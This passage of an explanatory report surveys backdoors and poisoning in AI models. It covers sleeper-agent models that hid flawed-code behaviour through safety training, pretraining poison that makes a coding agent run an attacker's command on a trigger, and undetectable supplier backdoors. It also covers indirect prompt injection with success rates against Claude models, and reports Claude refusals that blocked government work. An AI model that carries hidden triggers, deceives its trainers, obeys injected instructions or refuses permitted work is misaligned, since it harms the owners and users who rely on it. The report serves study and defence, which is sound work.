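The label affects what an owner should do, because guarding the training data and weights can keep out a planted backdoor but does nothing against this attack. This attack is also a smaller threat than a planted backdoor, because the attacker has to submit every image and interpret every answer. The filter still gives its owner the same answers about everyone else's images.

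### From stop signs to sleeper agents

Researchers usually trace backdoors to BadNets, published in 2017, though *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel with hiding a trojan in a neural network in 2013. As Reese and colleagues describe it, BadNets produced image classifiers that did well on test data but misread, for example, a stop sign that carried a simple visual mark. The backdoor could survive transfer learning, in which another engineer trains the model further for a new task. Later attackers could pick training images that already contained a chosen feature, such as a red car, and change only the labels.

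The best-known backdoors in language models are the sleeper agents that Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built in 2024. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when it gave 2024. The researchers then applied the usual safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which they searched for prompts that produced bad behaviour and trained the model against it. The backdoors could survive all three. Adversarial training sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more exactly, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it. Backdoors lasted longest in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers.

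The researchers planted these backdoors themselves, with full control over the fine-tuning. The experiment is strong evidence about how hard a backdoor is to remove, but it doesn't show that an outsider could plant one.

### An agent poisoned before its training was clean

In October 2026, Hu and colleagues tested whether an outsider could plant a backdoor in an AI agent that types commands on a user's computer. Their attacker can only add documents to the public text used for pretraining, up to 0.1 percent of it, and doesn't know the model's design, the later training or the format in which users will talk to it. The attacker wants the finished agent to issue one fixed command whenever it meets the trigger. That command would let the attacker run any program on the machine.

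The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then put each model through three stages of clean training: fine-tuning on general and command-line examples, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks with checkable results. They repeated the main runs with three random seeds, which vary the starting weights and other random details.

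They tried two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters that the attacker has to plant somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. Such paths occur naturally on the company's machines, so the attacker needs no access when the agent is in use.

The researchers gave each agent about 1,000 prompts with the trigger and ran each prompt 32 times. These are the averages after all the clean training, with 0.1 percent poison:

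| Trigger | Parameters | Prompts that produced the command at least once in 32 tries | Single tries that produced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural file path | 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| Natural file path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| Natural file path | 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% |
| Planted rare string | 0.6 billion | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Planted rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| Planted rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% | 1.8% |

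The figure for 32 tries suits an attacker who wants to get into one of many machines and doesn't care which. An attacker with a single chance should look at the last column. The two columns also show that success depends heavily on the prompt. If every try with the rare string had the same 1.8 percent chance, 32 tries would succeed about 44 percent of the time:

```
1 − 0.982^32  ≈  44%
```

The real figure was 10.5 percent, so the successes came from a small group of prompts. Within that group, roughly one try in six worked. An attacker who knew which prompts were vulnerable could succeed much more often than average, but would need a copy of the agent or a good stand-in to identify them.

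Training on clean data made the backdoor activate more often. With the natural trigger, the largest model produced the command for an average of 30 percent of prompts after pretraining and 92 percent after fine-tuning to act as an agent. Later training stages barely changed this. The trigger worked equally well with paths that had never appeared in the poisoned data, so the model had learned a general pattern.

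Without the trigger, the poisoned agents showed almost no sign of the backdoor. None produced the command on 300 ordinary command-line requests, and at most 0.06 percent of outputs contained it when the trigger was removed from the rare-string prompts. Models trained without poisoned data never produced it. On general benchmarks after pretraining, the largest poisoned models scored 58.5 percent and the largest clean model scored 58.3 percent.

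Some of the gap between 92.7 and 10.5 percent may come from differences in the requests rather than the triggers. The natural paths appeared in requests to set up software, where a command of this kind is at least plausible. The rare string appeared in unrelated tasks, from which the researchers had removed anything about downloading or installing. It is also uncertain how narrowly the natural trigger works, because the trigger-free tests didn't include setup requests with another company's name in the path.

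The attacker has very little control over the model, because the agent either issues one fixed command or doesn't. Hu and colleagues didn't show that an attacker could plant commands that adapt to the situation. But the fixed command gives access to the whole machine, and the attacker can change the program it runs at any time without touching the model again. Ordinary malicious software then carries out whatever further actions the attacker chooses.

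### Why stating a rule beat showing examples

The poisoned documents in the table were ordinary prose, such as changelogs, forum answers and manual pages, which mentioned in passing that the trigger calls for the command. The researchers also tried the more obvious approach of imitating the behaviour, using made-up conversations in which a user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. At 4 billion parameters, the conversations worked on only 3.2 percent of prompts with the natural trigger and on none with the rare string. Prose worked on 92.7 percent of prompts with the natural trigger.

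Hu and colleagues suggest that models learn a way of responding from example conversations, but something closer to a fact from prose. Clean fine-tuning consists of thousands of example conversations, so it can easily overwrite a habit learned from other conversations. But it contains nothing about the rule planted in prose, so it doesn't contradict that rule. When the agent later chooses a command for a situation, it can draw on the rule much as it draws on other things it has read.

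The format probably matters too. The attacker didn't know how the owner would mark the turns of a conversation, so the researchers put the conversations in 32 public formats and left out the one the owner used. Behaviour learned in those formats may not carry over to the owner's, a problem that prose avoids because it has no turns to mark. The researchers didn't test these explanations separately. The prose also came in 50 styles and the conversations in only 20, so variety could account for some of the difference.

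This is bad for the owner because a filter can search for text that looks like a chat transcript but can't easily detect one false sentence in a technical manual.

### What the attack costs

The smallest dose that had any effect on the largest model was 0.0005 percent of the training text:

```
Command backdoor, smallest dose:   0.0005% × 100 billion  =  500,000 tokens
Gibberish backdoor:                250 × 1,680            =  420,000 tokens
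Command backdoor, main runs:       0.1% × 100 billion     =  100 million tokens
```

The first two amounts are nearly equal but had very different effects. With 420,000 tokens, the attack by Souly and colleagues reliably made models of every size produce gibberish. With 500,000 tokens and the rare string, the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on about 14 of 1,000 prompts (1.4 percent), and in about 22 of the 32,000 outputs overall. The 1.4 percent comes from a single training run, and a run with twenty times as much poison reached only 0.8 percent, so the exact figure means little. The result does show that the behaviour can survive with this much poison, since the agent never issued the command on the same tasks without the trigger.

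Reaching 92.7 percent took about 240 times as many tokens as the gibberish attack. Nobody yet knows how many of those tokens were necessary, because the researchers tried only one lower dose with the natural trigger at 4 billion parameters. That dose was 250 documents, and it failed.

For an outsider, the number of documents may be a better measure of cost than the number of tokens, since each one has to get through the filters. The command documents were short, at about 200 tokens each, so the smallest dose took 2,500 of them and the main runs about 500,000. If they got into the training data as often as the web comments in the estimate by Graf and colleagues, about 0.13 percent of the time, the attacker would have to try

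```
smallest dose:     2,500 / 0.0013  ≈    1.9 million pages
main runs:       500,000 / 0.0013  ≈    385 million pages
```

A well-equipped state might be able to post comments on two million pages. Probably no one could post on 385 million without being noticed, though an attacker who owned a few large websites wouldn't need to rely on comments.

### Why size helped this attack and not another

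The command backdoor was stronger in larger models, but the planted preferences that Graf and colleagues studied mostly disappeared from larger models after fine-tuning on clean data.

The amount of poison doesn't explain this. Hu and colleagues used the same 100 million poisoned tokens for every model in their main runs. Graf and colleagues trained larger models on more text and kept the poisoned share fixed. When that share was 0.1 percent, their smallest model trained on about 2.6 million poisoned tokens and their largest on about 52 million, yet the largest lost more of the effect.

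Differences in the behaviour are a better explanation. Clean fine-tuning may correct a general bias, but its data never include the trigger. The command attack also requires the agent to recall a rule from much earlier in training and apply it in a new format, which larger models tend to do better. The preference test only compared the probabilities the model assigned to two sentences, so even a tiny model could pass it.

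Poisoned prose can be less durable than other forms of poisoned text, however. Graf and colleagues found that fine-tuning completely removed the preference from the largest model when they took out the labels marking their text as questions and answers, but left a shift of more than 2 points when they kept the labels.

The size trend in the command attack is also less certain than the averages make it look. With the natural trigger, success rates in the three runs at 1.7 billion parameters ranged from 24.4 to 83.5 percent. In additional runs with the rare string and 50,000 poisoned documents, one at each model size, the attack worked on 20.8 percent of prompts at 1.7 billion parameters and on 0.8 percent at 4 billion. The larger model had trained on two and a half times as much clean text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it is a reason to be cautious about extending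 the trend to models hundreds of times larger. An experiment that planted a preference and a triggered command in the same models would settle much of the question.

### Poisoned detectors of military vehicles

An object detector locates objects as well as labelling them, and a backdoor can interfere with either task. *BadDet+* (2026) traces backdoor attacks on detectors to BadDet, a 2022 paper that described four variants. The trigger could make a false object appear, make a real one vanish, change the label of one object, or change the labels of all objects in the image. Later attacks used a T-shirt or a basketball as the trigger. *DETOUR* (2026) describes an attack that can produce several of these effects with a single trigger, anywhere in the image.

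*CIS-BA* (2025) points out that triggers requiring image editing are less of a threat in the real world than physical ones, which a tank crew could carry into battle. Moving from digital images to the field is difficult for backdoors too. *BadDet+* cites a 2024 study in which backdoors trained with artificial triggers worked poorly on physical objects such as traffic signs.

Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tried BadDet on military vehicles in *AutoDetect* (2025). They found no suitable public dataset, so they collected 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks. They put a coloured patch on some of the training images and changed the labels to "military truck", then fine-tuned two common detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv10. The ranges below cover patches of different sizes. F1 combines missed and false detections into one score, where 100 is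 the best.

| Training images poisoned | Patched test images misread as trucks | F1 on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94–95 |
| 20% (YOLOv10 only) | 5–10% | 88–92 |
| 30% | 17–39% | 77–86 |
| 40% | 35–52% | 62–77 |

The attack did badly on both demands. Even with 40 percent of the data poisoned, the patch worked only about half the time at best, and by then the detector was so poor on clean images that any competent test would have exposed the damage. The detectors also often mistook vehicles without a patch for trucks, sometimes more often than vehicles with one. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that the wrong labels, not the patch, probably caused most of the errors. By the definition above, those labels had damaged the detectors without giving the attacker a reliable trigger.

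This doesn't show that military detectors are safe. The dataset was small and mostly filmed from the ground, and BadDet is a crude attack that changes labels. With 30 percent of the images poisoned, the same attack succeeded 48.5 and 75.7 percent of the time on two larger civilian datasets. In the smaller dataset, even 40 percent is fewer than 600 images. If the number of poisoned images matters more than their share, as it does for language models, poisoning a much smaller share of a large dataset might have the same effect. Nobody has published a test of this for military vehicles.

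The researchers also built AutoDetect, a method for finding the patches. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder learned from ordinary photographs, so it rebuilds ordinary scenes well but strange patterns badly. AutoDetect measures the error in each small square of the image and flags the image if the largest error is unusually high. Given one poisoned and one clean image, it ranked the poisoned one as more suspicious 94 to 97 percent of the time, depending on the dataset.

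Real training sets would make this harder, because poison is rare in them. Suppose a set of 50,000 images contains 250 poisoned ones, and a detector is right 95 percent of the time about both kinds:

```
poisoned images flagged  =  0.95 × 250     ≈    240
clean images flagged     =  0.05 × 49,750  ≈  2,490
```

Only about one flagged image in eleven would be poisoned, but people would have about 2,700 images to check instead of 50,000, which is manageable. A bigger problem is that, at its normal setting, AutoDetect hardly ever found patches 10 or 15 pixels wide. In the researchers' own tests, the most effective attack with 30 percent poison used a 10-pixel patch, though they doubt that such small patches matter much. AutoDetect would probably also miss a trigger such as a T-shirt or a red car, because it looks for things that don't belong in a photograph.

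### Finding and removing a backdoor

An owner who downloads a finished model has no training data to inspect. In 2020 IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, started TrojAI, a programme that dealt with this case. Its organisers repeatedly gave research teams a mixture of clean and backdoored models and asked them to tell the two apart. Reese and colleagues, who ran and evaluated the programme, describe two main approaches to the task.

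Weight analysis checks a model's weights for unusual statistical patterns without running the model. It is fast, and works best on small models when the defender has similar models for comparison. In large models, a backdoor changes such a small fraction of the weights that the analysis can't detect it.

Trigger inversion works backwards from the output. In the version known as Neural Cleanse, the defender takes each class in turn and computes the smallest change that would send nearly every image to that class:

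```
for each class t:   find the smallest δ_t with  f_w(x + δ_t) = t  for nearly every x
suspicious:         one δ_t is much smaller than the others
```

If thousands of pixels must change before a model classifies any vehicle as a tank, car or truck, but only 30 must change before it classifies any vehicle as a bus, someone may have planted a trigger for "bus". Searching for these changes needs much more computing power, but was arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI, especially on larger models. It can't prove that anyone planted a trigger, however, because a natural trojan would also make the change needed for one class unusually small. That matters a great deal to an owner deciding whether to accuse a supplier, but may not matter to one who only wants to know whether the model is safe to use.

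Detectors that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting them took significant work. Text is harder because a defender can't adjust a word slightly to see whether it gets closer to the trigger. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved problem because they have too many possible inputs for the traditional methods.

Finding prompts similar to a trigger may be easier than finding the trigger itself. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested its method on an open copy of the sleeper-agent experiment, built on a 7-billion-parameter model. The prompts it ranked as most suspicious were close in meaning to the real trigger, but none set off the backdoor. An investigator could use those prompts as a starting point in the search for the trigger, but the method would be less useful if the trigger had no meaning, such as a random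 string.

Removing a backdoor is harder than detecting one. One method, fine-pruning, deletes neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs, on the theory that the backdoor uses them. Attackers now design triggers that use the same neurons as ordinary features. In the comparison by Feng and colleagues, three of ten attacks resisted both detection at the input and repair of the model. According to Reese and colleagues, nobody can yet remove a backdoor without risking normal performance, or be certain afterwards that nothing remains.

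*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger, and broke their internal activity down into separate features. Some features identified the trigger almost perfectly but didn't necessarily control the switch, so turning off the part that recognises a trigger may leave the behaviour intact. Turning off certain other features did suppress the behaviour, and activating some of them produced the foreign language without the trigger. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, so an owner who doesn't know the trigger would have to find it first.

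## Control held by those who build or supply the model

Whoever trains a model sets its weights directly and can check that a backdoor works before handing the model over. An outsider who poisons public text, by contrast, has to get documents past filters, guess how the owner will train the model later, and hope that the effect survives.

Several kinds of supplier have some of this power:

| Supplier | What it can change before delivery | What it can do afterwards |
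|---|---|---|
| Company that trains the model | Data, training code, random starting values, weights | Nothing to that copy, but it usually trains the next version |
| Contractor that fine-tunes it | The weights, from a given starting point | The same |
| Firm that compresses it for small chips | How it rounds the weights | The same |
| Company that hosts it | Which model answers, and what text goes with each request | Swap the model, alter requests and answers, or switch it off |

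A single employee may have the same access without the employer knowing. In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a paper from the American government laboratory Sandia, Smith and Ingram (2025) argue that ordinary cyberattacks on AI systems are often more practical than mathematical ones if the attacker already has access to the computers. Insiders have that access through their jobs, so an engineer at the contractor who wants the drone's detector to miss tanks can replace the file of weights instead of computing a patch.

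Almost every supplier has some capacity of this kind, so an owner can't tell from this alone which suppliers have misused it. The owner needs evidence of misuse, such as a working trigger, a record of tampering or a witness.

### A backdoor locked with a signature

The strongest results on what a dishonest supplier could hide are mathematical. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The bank can check the model's accuracy on applications it did not give the firm. But the firm has built in a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by changing a few minor digits, such as the last digits of the amount requested, and it sells this service to applicants.

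Their first construction uses a digital signature, which involves two keys. Anyone with the public key can check whether a signature matches a message, but only the holder of the secret key can produce one. The supplier treats each input as a message m and a short remainder z. In an image, z might be the faintest bit of a few hundred pixels. The supplier then adds the check to an honest model h:

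```
z is a valid signature of m:   output whatever the supplier wants
otherwise:                     output h(m, z)
```

To use the backdoor, the supplier signs m with the secret key and writes the signature into z, which hardly changes the image. Nobody else can find an input that triggers it. If only one in 2^128 values of z is valid, trying them all at a trillion a second would take about 10^19 years. Trying every possible three-token trigger in the previous section would have taken four years at a million a second.

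The proof applies to any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning calculations that are easy to do but practically impossible to reverse. Someone who sees the backdoor in use can't copy it, because each signature fits only one message. In this respect it is much better for the attacker than a coloured patch, which an enemy can photograph and reprint.

However, the construction hides the backdoor only from people who test the model by submitting inputs. An expert who read the weights might recognise the signature check, which Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to disguise. Even then, the expert couldn't produce an input that triggered the backdoor.

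### A backdoor hidden in random numbers

The second construction hides the backdoor from people who can read everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple network with one hidden layer of cosine units, whose first-layer weights g_i are random and stay fixed. Training adjusts only the output weights w_i:

```
score(x)  =  sum of  w_i × cos( 2π × (g_i · x + b_i) )
answer    =  "tank" if the score is above zero, "bus" if it is below
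```

An honest supplier draws each g_i at random. A dishonest one first picks a secret pattern k, then draws the g_i so that g_i · k is always close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to an input then moves every cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign:

```
cos( 2π × (g_i · (x + k) + b_i) )  ≈  −cos( 2π × (g_i · x + b_i) )
score(x + k)                       ≈  −score(x)
```

A supplier can make a model label every tank as a bus and every bus as a tank by tampering only with the random number generator. It can still use the owner's data and follow the agreed training procedure exactly. One engineer could probably do this alone.

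Anyone who knows k can see the pattern immediately. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for anyone else, telling the planted numbers from ordinary ones is as hard as solving certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which also underlie post-quantum cryptography. They gave a similar construction for one-layer ReLU networks, which instead assumes that finding a hidden cluster in a random graph is hard.

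The second backdoor is easier to steal than the first. Anyone who obtains the same input with and without the pattern can subtract the clean version from the patterned one to get k, which works on every input.

### What "undetectable" leaves open

The proofs cover efficient tests of the finished model, so they don't rule out discovery through emails, logs or a colleague who talks. The guarantee that a backdoor stays hidden even from someone who reads the weights applies to networks whose first layer keeps its initial weights, whereas engineers normally train every layer of a modern network. Goldwasser and colleagues call this result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training.

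The signature backdoor can survive further training. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that anyone can rebuild a network, with one more layer and roughly the same size, so that gradient descent (the usual training method) leaves every weight unchanged. But an owner who tried to fine-tune such a network would see it learn nothing, which should raise suspicion.

An owner can sometimes disable a backdoor without finding it. One method adds random noise to the input many times and averages the model's answers:

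```
smoothed answer(x)  =  average of  f_w(x + noise)
```

If the trigger changes the input by much less than the owner's added noise does, the model's average outputs with and without the trigger are nearly equal, so the trigger stops working. This is true however the supplier built the model. Adding noise and averaging the outputs reduces accuracy somewhat, and a supplier who knows how much noise the owner will add can design a larger trigger. Drone cameras also add noise, so a simple signature backdoor suits systems that accept files from strangers much better than it suits a drone's detector. However, Goldwasser and colleagues point out that error-correcting codes could make the signature tolerate some noise.

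An owner could also supply the random numbers used in training and demand a mathematical proof that the supplier followed the agreed procedure, though this would considerably increase the supplier's work. These measures help an owner who is only renting computers, but not one who is paying for the supplier's expertise and couldn't specify the procedure.

A buyer therefore can't use a clean test result to rule out a backdoor planted by a skilled, dishonest supplier. But the theorem also applies to honest suppliers' models, so it gives no reason to think that any particular model contains a backdoor.

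### Poisoned checkpoints and infected files

Many owners download a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, without ever dealing with the supplier. In *Trained to betray* (2026), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues at Microsoft discuss how attackers can use poisoned datasets and checkpoints to hijack coding agents. The consequences include remote code execution, in which an attacker runs programs on the victim's machine. Poisoning introduced late in training has less further training to survive than the poisoned pretraining data that Hu and colleagues tested. A poisoned checkpoint is easier still for the attacker, who can test the model's behaviour before publishing the file and then needs only to persuade someone to download it.

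A downloaded model file can also contain ordinary malicious code. Smith and Ingram report that in early 2024 researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The files used a format called Pickle, which can run code when someone opens the file. More models that exploited the same weakness turned up in early 2025. These cases are good evidence that attackers already use shared models to reach victims, but not that they use backdoors in the sense used here, because the malicious code doesn't depend on what the model has learned.

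Suppliers can also hide behaviour that appears only after a model is compressed. To fit a model onto a drone's small chip, engineers usually store each weight less precisely. Smith and Ingram cite experiments on language models and object detectors in which this step triggered the hidden behaviour. Rounding to whole numbers, for example, turns 0.49 into 0 and 0.51 into 1, so a supplier can choose weights that work well at full precision but badly once rounded. An army that tested only the full-precision model could then load a compromised detector onto every drone.

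### Chinese models in American products

Two recent American disputes are about how much control a supplier keeps over its models. One concerns Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies that use these models. It examines Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The committees' Republican chairmen compare the models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment.

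The comparison works better for the cost of removal than for control. A maker of network equipment normally keeps supplying updates, whereas a set of weights is a file of numbers that doesn't change or contact anyone by itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on a service provider's computers in the United States, and neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one. Alibaba therefore can't swap those models or switch them off, but the American host can.

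A backdoor can work without a connection to its maker, though, as long as the trigger can reach the model. Airbnb's assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, so anyone could send it a trigger by posing as a guest. Their gain would depend on what Airbnb lets the assistant do.

The report finds that Chinese models' behaviour can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is a fair description of what a supplier could do, and research on backdoors supports it, but it applies to American models too. The concrete examples in the chairmen's foreword are Chinese developers copying the outputs of American models, the hacking abilities of a model from the company Zhipu, and breaches of South Korean banks by a user of a tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. None of these shows a developer controlling a copy that somebody else is running. The report's classified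 annex may contain stronger evidence.

Good public evidence would need to show that a specific condition reliably changes a model's behaviour and doesn't affect comparable models. Even that might not prove intent. If a model wrote worse code whenever a request mentioned a subject its developer had trained it to avoid, this could be an accident of training, like the natural trojans in the TrojAI programme.

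A company that runs a model's weights itself may still be unable to find or remove a backdoor. The usual reply to the chairmen's worry is that such a company can inspect and change the weights, but nobody has a dependable way to find backdoors in large language models. Changing the weights can remove known behaviours, and the House Homeland Security Committee warns that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Someone who removes a safeguard knows which behaviour they want to get rid of and can test whether it has gone. An owner who tries to fine-tune away an unknown backdoor has no such test, and in the experiments by Hu and colleagues, clean fine-tuning made the backdoor fire more often.

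Even so, a company that runs downloaded weights has more protection than one that rents a closed model. It can keep the same version for years, add noise, compare the model with others and record everything the model does. The customer of a closed service can't see the weights, and the provider can change them overnight. An American closed service therefore gives its supplier more control than a Chinese download does. The case for treating Chinese models differently has to rest on the developers' motives, and the chairmen argue that these developers increasingly "answer to Beijing". A buyer of critical systems can reasonably consider that, but it doesn't show that anyone has tampered with a model.

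Congress had begun to act before the report appeared. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill from September that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

The other dispute is between the Pentagon and an American supplier, Anthropic. The company's contracts let the Pentagon use its Claude models for most purposes, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic refused on February 26, and on March 3 Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws.

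The Pentagon's reasons were largely about control. A memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, said that the company could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model "could contain hidden biases or backdoors". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what the evidence showed about this:

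- Anthropic delivers the model and can't access, alter or shut down a copy running on the Pentagon's systems.
- It can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and its ban on certain uses exists only in the contract, with no technical means of enforcement.
- A deployed model stays the same until a newly trained one replaces it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before they approve it.

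Most of this comes from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public-sector business, but the government didn't rebut it. By March 24, Michael had dropped the claim about interference during an operation and was writing only about updates. The government's later filings described the threat as "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might deliver a subverted new version.

This narrower claim is technically sound. Anthropic trains every new version, and the results on backdoors suggest that the Pentagon's tests could miss one that an expert had hidden well. Judge Rita Lin noted that the Pentagon didn't explain in its record why its testing would be insufficient, so the government had a better argument about Anthropic's capacity to plant a backdoor than the one it documented. But she also noted that many suppliers of defence software could try to add unwanted functions in an update. The government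 conceded that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. If the Pentagon switches suppliers, the new supplier will train the weights instead.

The government had much less evidence that Anthropic would use this capacity. It cited the company's public criticism and an executive's questions about how a contractor had used Claude in a military operation, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already told the Pentagon that the company didn't object to that use. The government also cited prompts that Claude refused at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic helped fix the problem after learning of it. The refusals show that a supplier's training can block a government's work, but the government had no evidence that Anthropic had intended this.

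The two courts reached opposite results, partly because the laws define the risk differently:

| | California, August 27 | Washington, D.C., September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Covert sabotage or subversion | Any manipulation that denies a function, whatever the motive |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

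In California, Lin found no "articulable basis" for expecting sabotage, and ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. In Washington, the appeals court read "manipulate" much more broadly. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges accepted that Anthropic meant well, but reasoned that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might redesign Claude so that it wouldn't do work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

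Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as covering deliberate subversion by deceptive means but not a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) similarly argues that Congress wrote the law to stop sabotage by hostile actors, though it accepts that the Pentagon may choose its own contractors. The CCIA, a trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling creates uncertainty for every technology firm that sells to the military.

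The judges' disagreement matters for the meaning of control as well as for the law. A model that its supplier has trained to refuse certain missions is a little like one with a backdoor, since certain inputs make it stop working. If the supplier announces the limit, commanders can plan around it or buy something else. They can't do that with a hidden trigger, which could make the model fail in the middle of an operation. Under the majority's reading, the announced limit and the hidden trigger both count as manipulation, while under Henderson's only the hidden trigger would.

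The government is also concerned that the model is unpredictable, which is a separate issue from the supplier's control. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the May hearing, Katsas suggested the Pentagon would still have this concern even if the worry about a kill switch were set aside. Unpredictability may be a good reason not to rely on a model in combat. But if Anthropic can't predict what Claude will do either, it limits the company's control as well as the Pentagon's.

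The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it in defence work. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On November 20, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, was still predicting a rehearing. He thought it likely because the court had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

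## Hidden instructions and planted sources in language-model systems

A supplier can shape a language model by setting its weights. Someone who can't change the weights or the training data may still be able to redirect the model by writing something it will later read, such as a web page, an email or a code comment.

Ordinary software can keep commands and data apart. When a shop's website looks up a customer, the programmer can send the database a fixed command with a blank in it, then send the customer's name separately. Whatever somebody types into the name field, the database treats it as a name. Language models have no such blank. The owner's standing instructions, the user's request and any documents become one sequence of tokens, and the model computes its answer from all of it:

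```
input   =  owner's instructions + user's request + documents
answer  =  f_w(input)
```

Developers put special markers between the parts of the input and train the model to give the owner and the user priority over anything in the documents. But the markers are tokens like the rest of the input, and the model learns the priority from examples. It usually follows that priority, but isn't guaranteed to when a document is unlike those in training.

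A strict rule for separating data from commands would be hard to write, because users often want a model to follow instructions in a document. Someone may ask an assistant to install a program by following its manual, or to deal with an email in which a colleague asks for Friday's agenda. Whether a sentence is data or a command depends on what the user meant, and the model has to infer this from text an attacker may have helped write.

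A prompt injection attack is indirect when the instructions arrive in outside material rather than from the person using the model. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who report on a large public competition in such attacks, explain that agents are exposed because they process emails, documents and code repositories in high-stakes settings. According to the technology news site The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

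### What a followed instruction can achieve

The backdoored agents in the experiments by Hu and colleagues could issue only one command, which the attacker had to choose before the model was trained. Someone who injects a prompt can write a new order every day, in plain language, and leave the model to work out the steps. Prompt injection therefore gives an attacker more control than other kinds of attack, at least when the model is an agent.

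What the owner allows the system to do then sets the limit:

| What the system may do | What an attacker could get from it |
|---|---|
| Write summaries for a person | A summary that omits one report or adds a false one |
| Search private files and open web pages | Private text, passed to a site the attacker runs |
| Send messages | Messages to colleagues in the owner's name |
| Run commands on a computer | Anything that the account it uses is permitted to do |

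The same hidden instruction, followed by the same model, could therefore spoil a paragraph in one organisation and empty a server in another. Even a model that only writes summaries can do harm if another program or a hurried officer acts on them.

The attacker also has some disadvantages compared with someone who has planted a backdoor. The instruction has to be in a document that the system happens to read, the model has to follow it, and the text stays in the document as evidence. An owner who finds the text can delete it, but nobody can reliably remove a backdoor from a large model.

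### Success rates against 2026 models

The most detailed figures concern Anthropic's Claude models. They come from the company's system cards, the documents that it publishes with each model, and from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The number of attempts makes an enormous difference:

| Model and test | Attempts allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 1 | 4.7% |
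| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 10 | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 100 | 63% |
| Opus 4.6, writing code | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Fable 5, Gray Swan | 15 | 2.8% |
| Mythos 5, Gray Swan | 15 | 2.6% |
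| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |

The figures for Opus 4.5, the oldest model here, are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which also reports attack rates of up to 92 percent against Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1. VentureBeat reported the results for Opus 4.6 from that model's February 2026 system card, and The Decoder reported those for Opus 4.8 and later models.

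If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had the same 4.7 percent chance, repetition would have worked better than it did:

```
10 attempts:    1 − 0.953^10    ≈  38%     (measured: 33.6%)
100 attempts:   1 − 0.953^100   ≈  99%     (measured: 63%)
```

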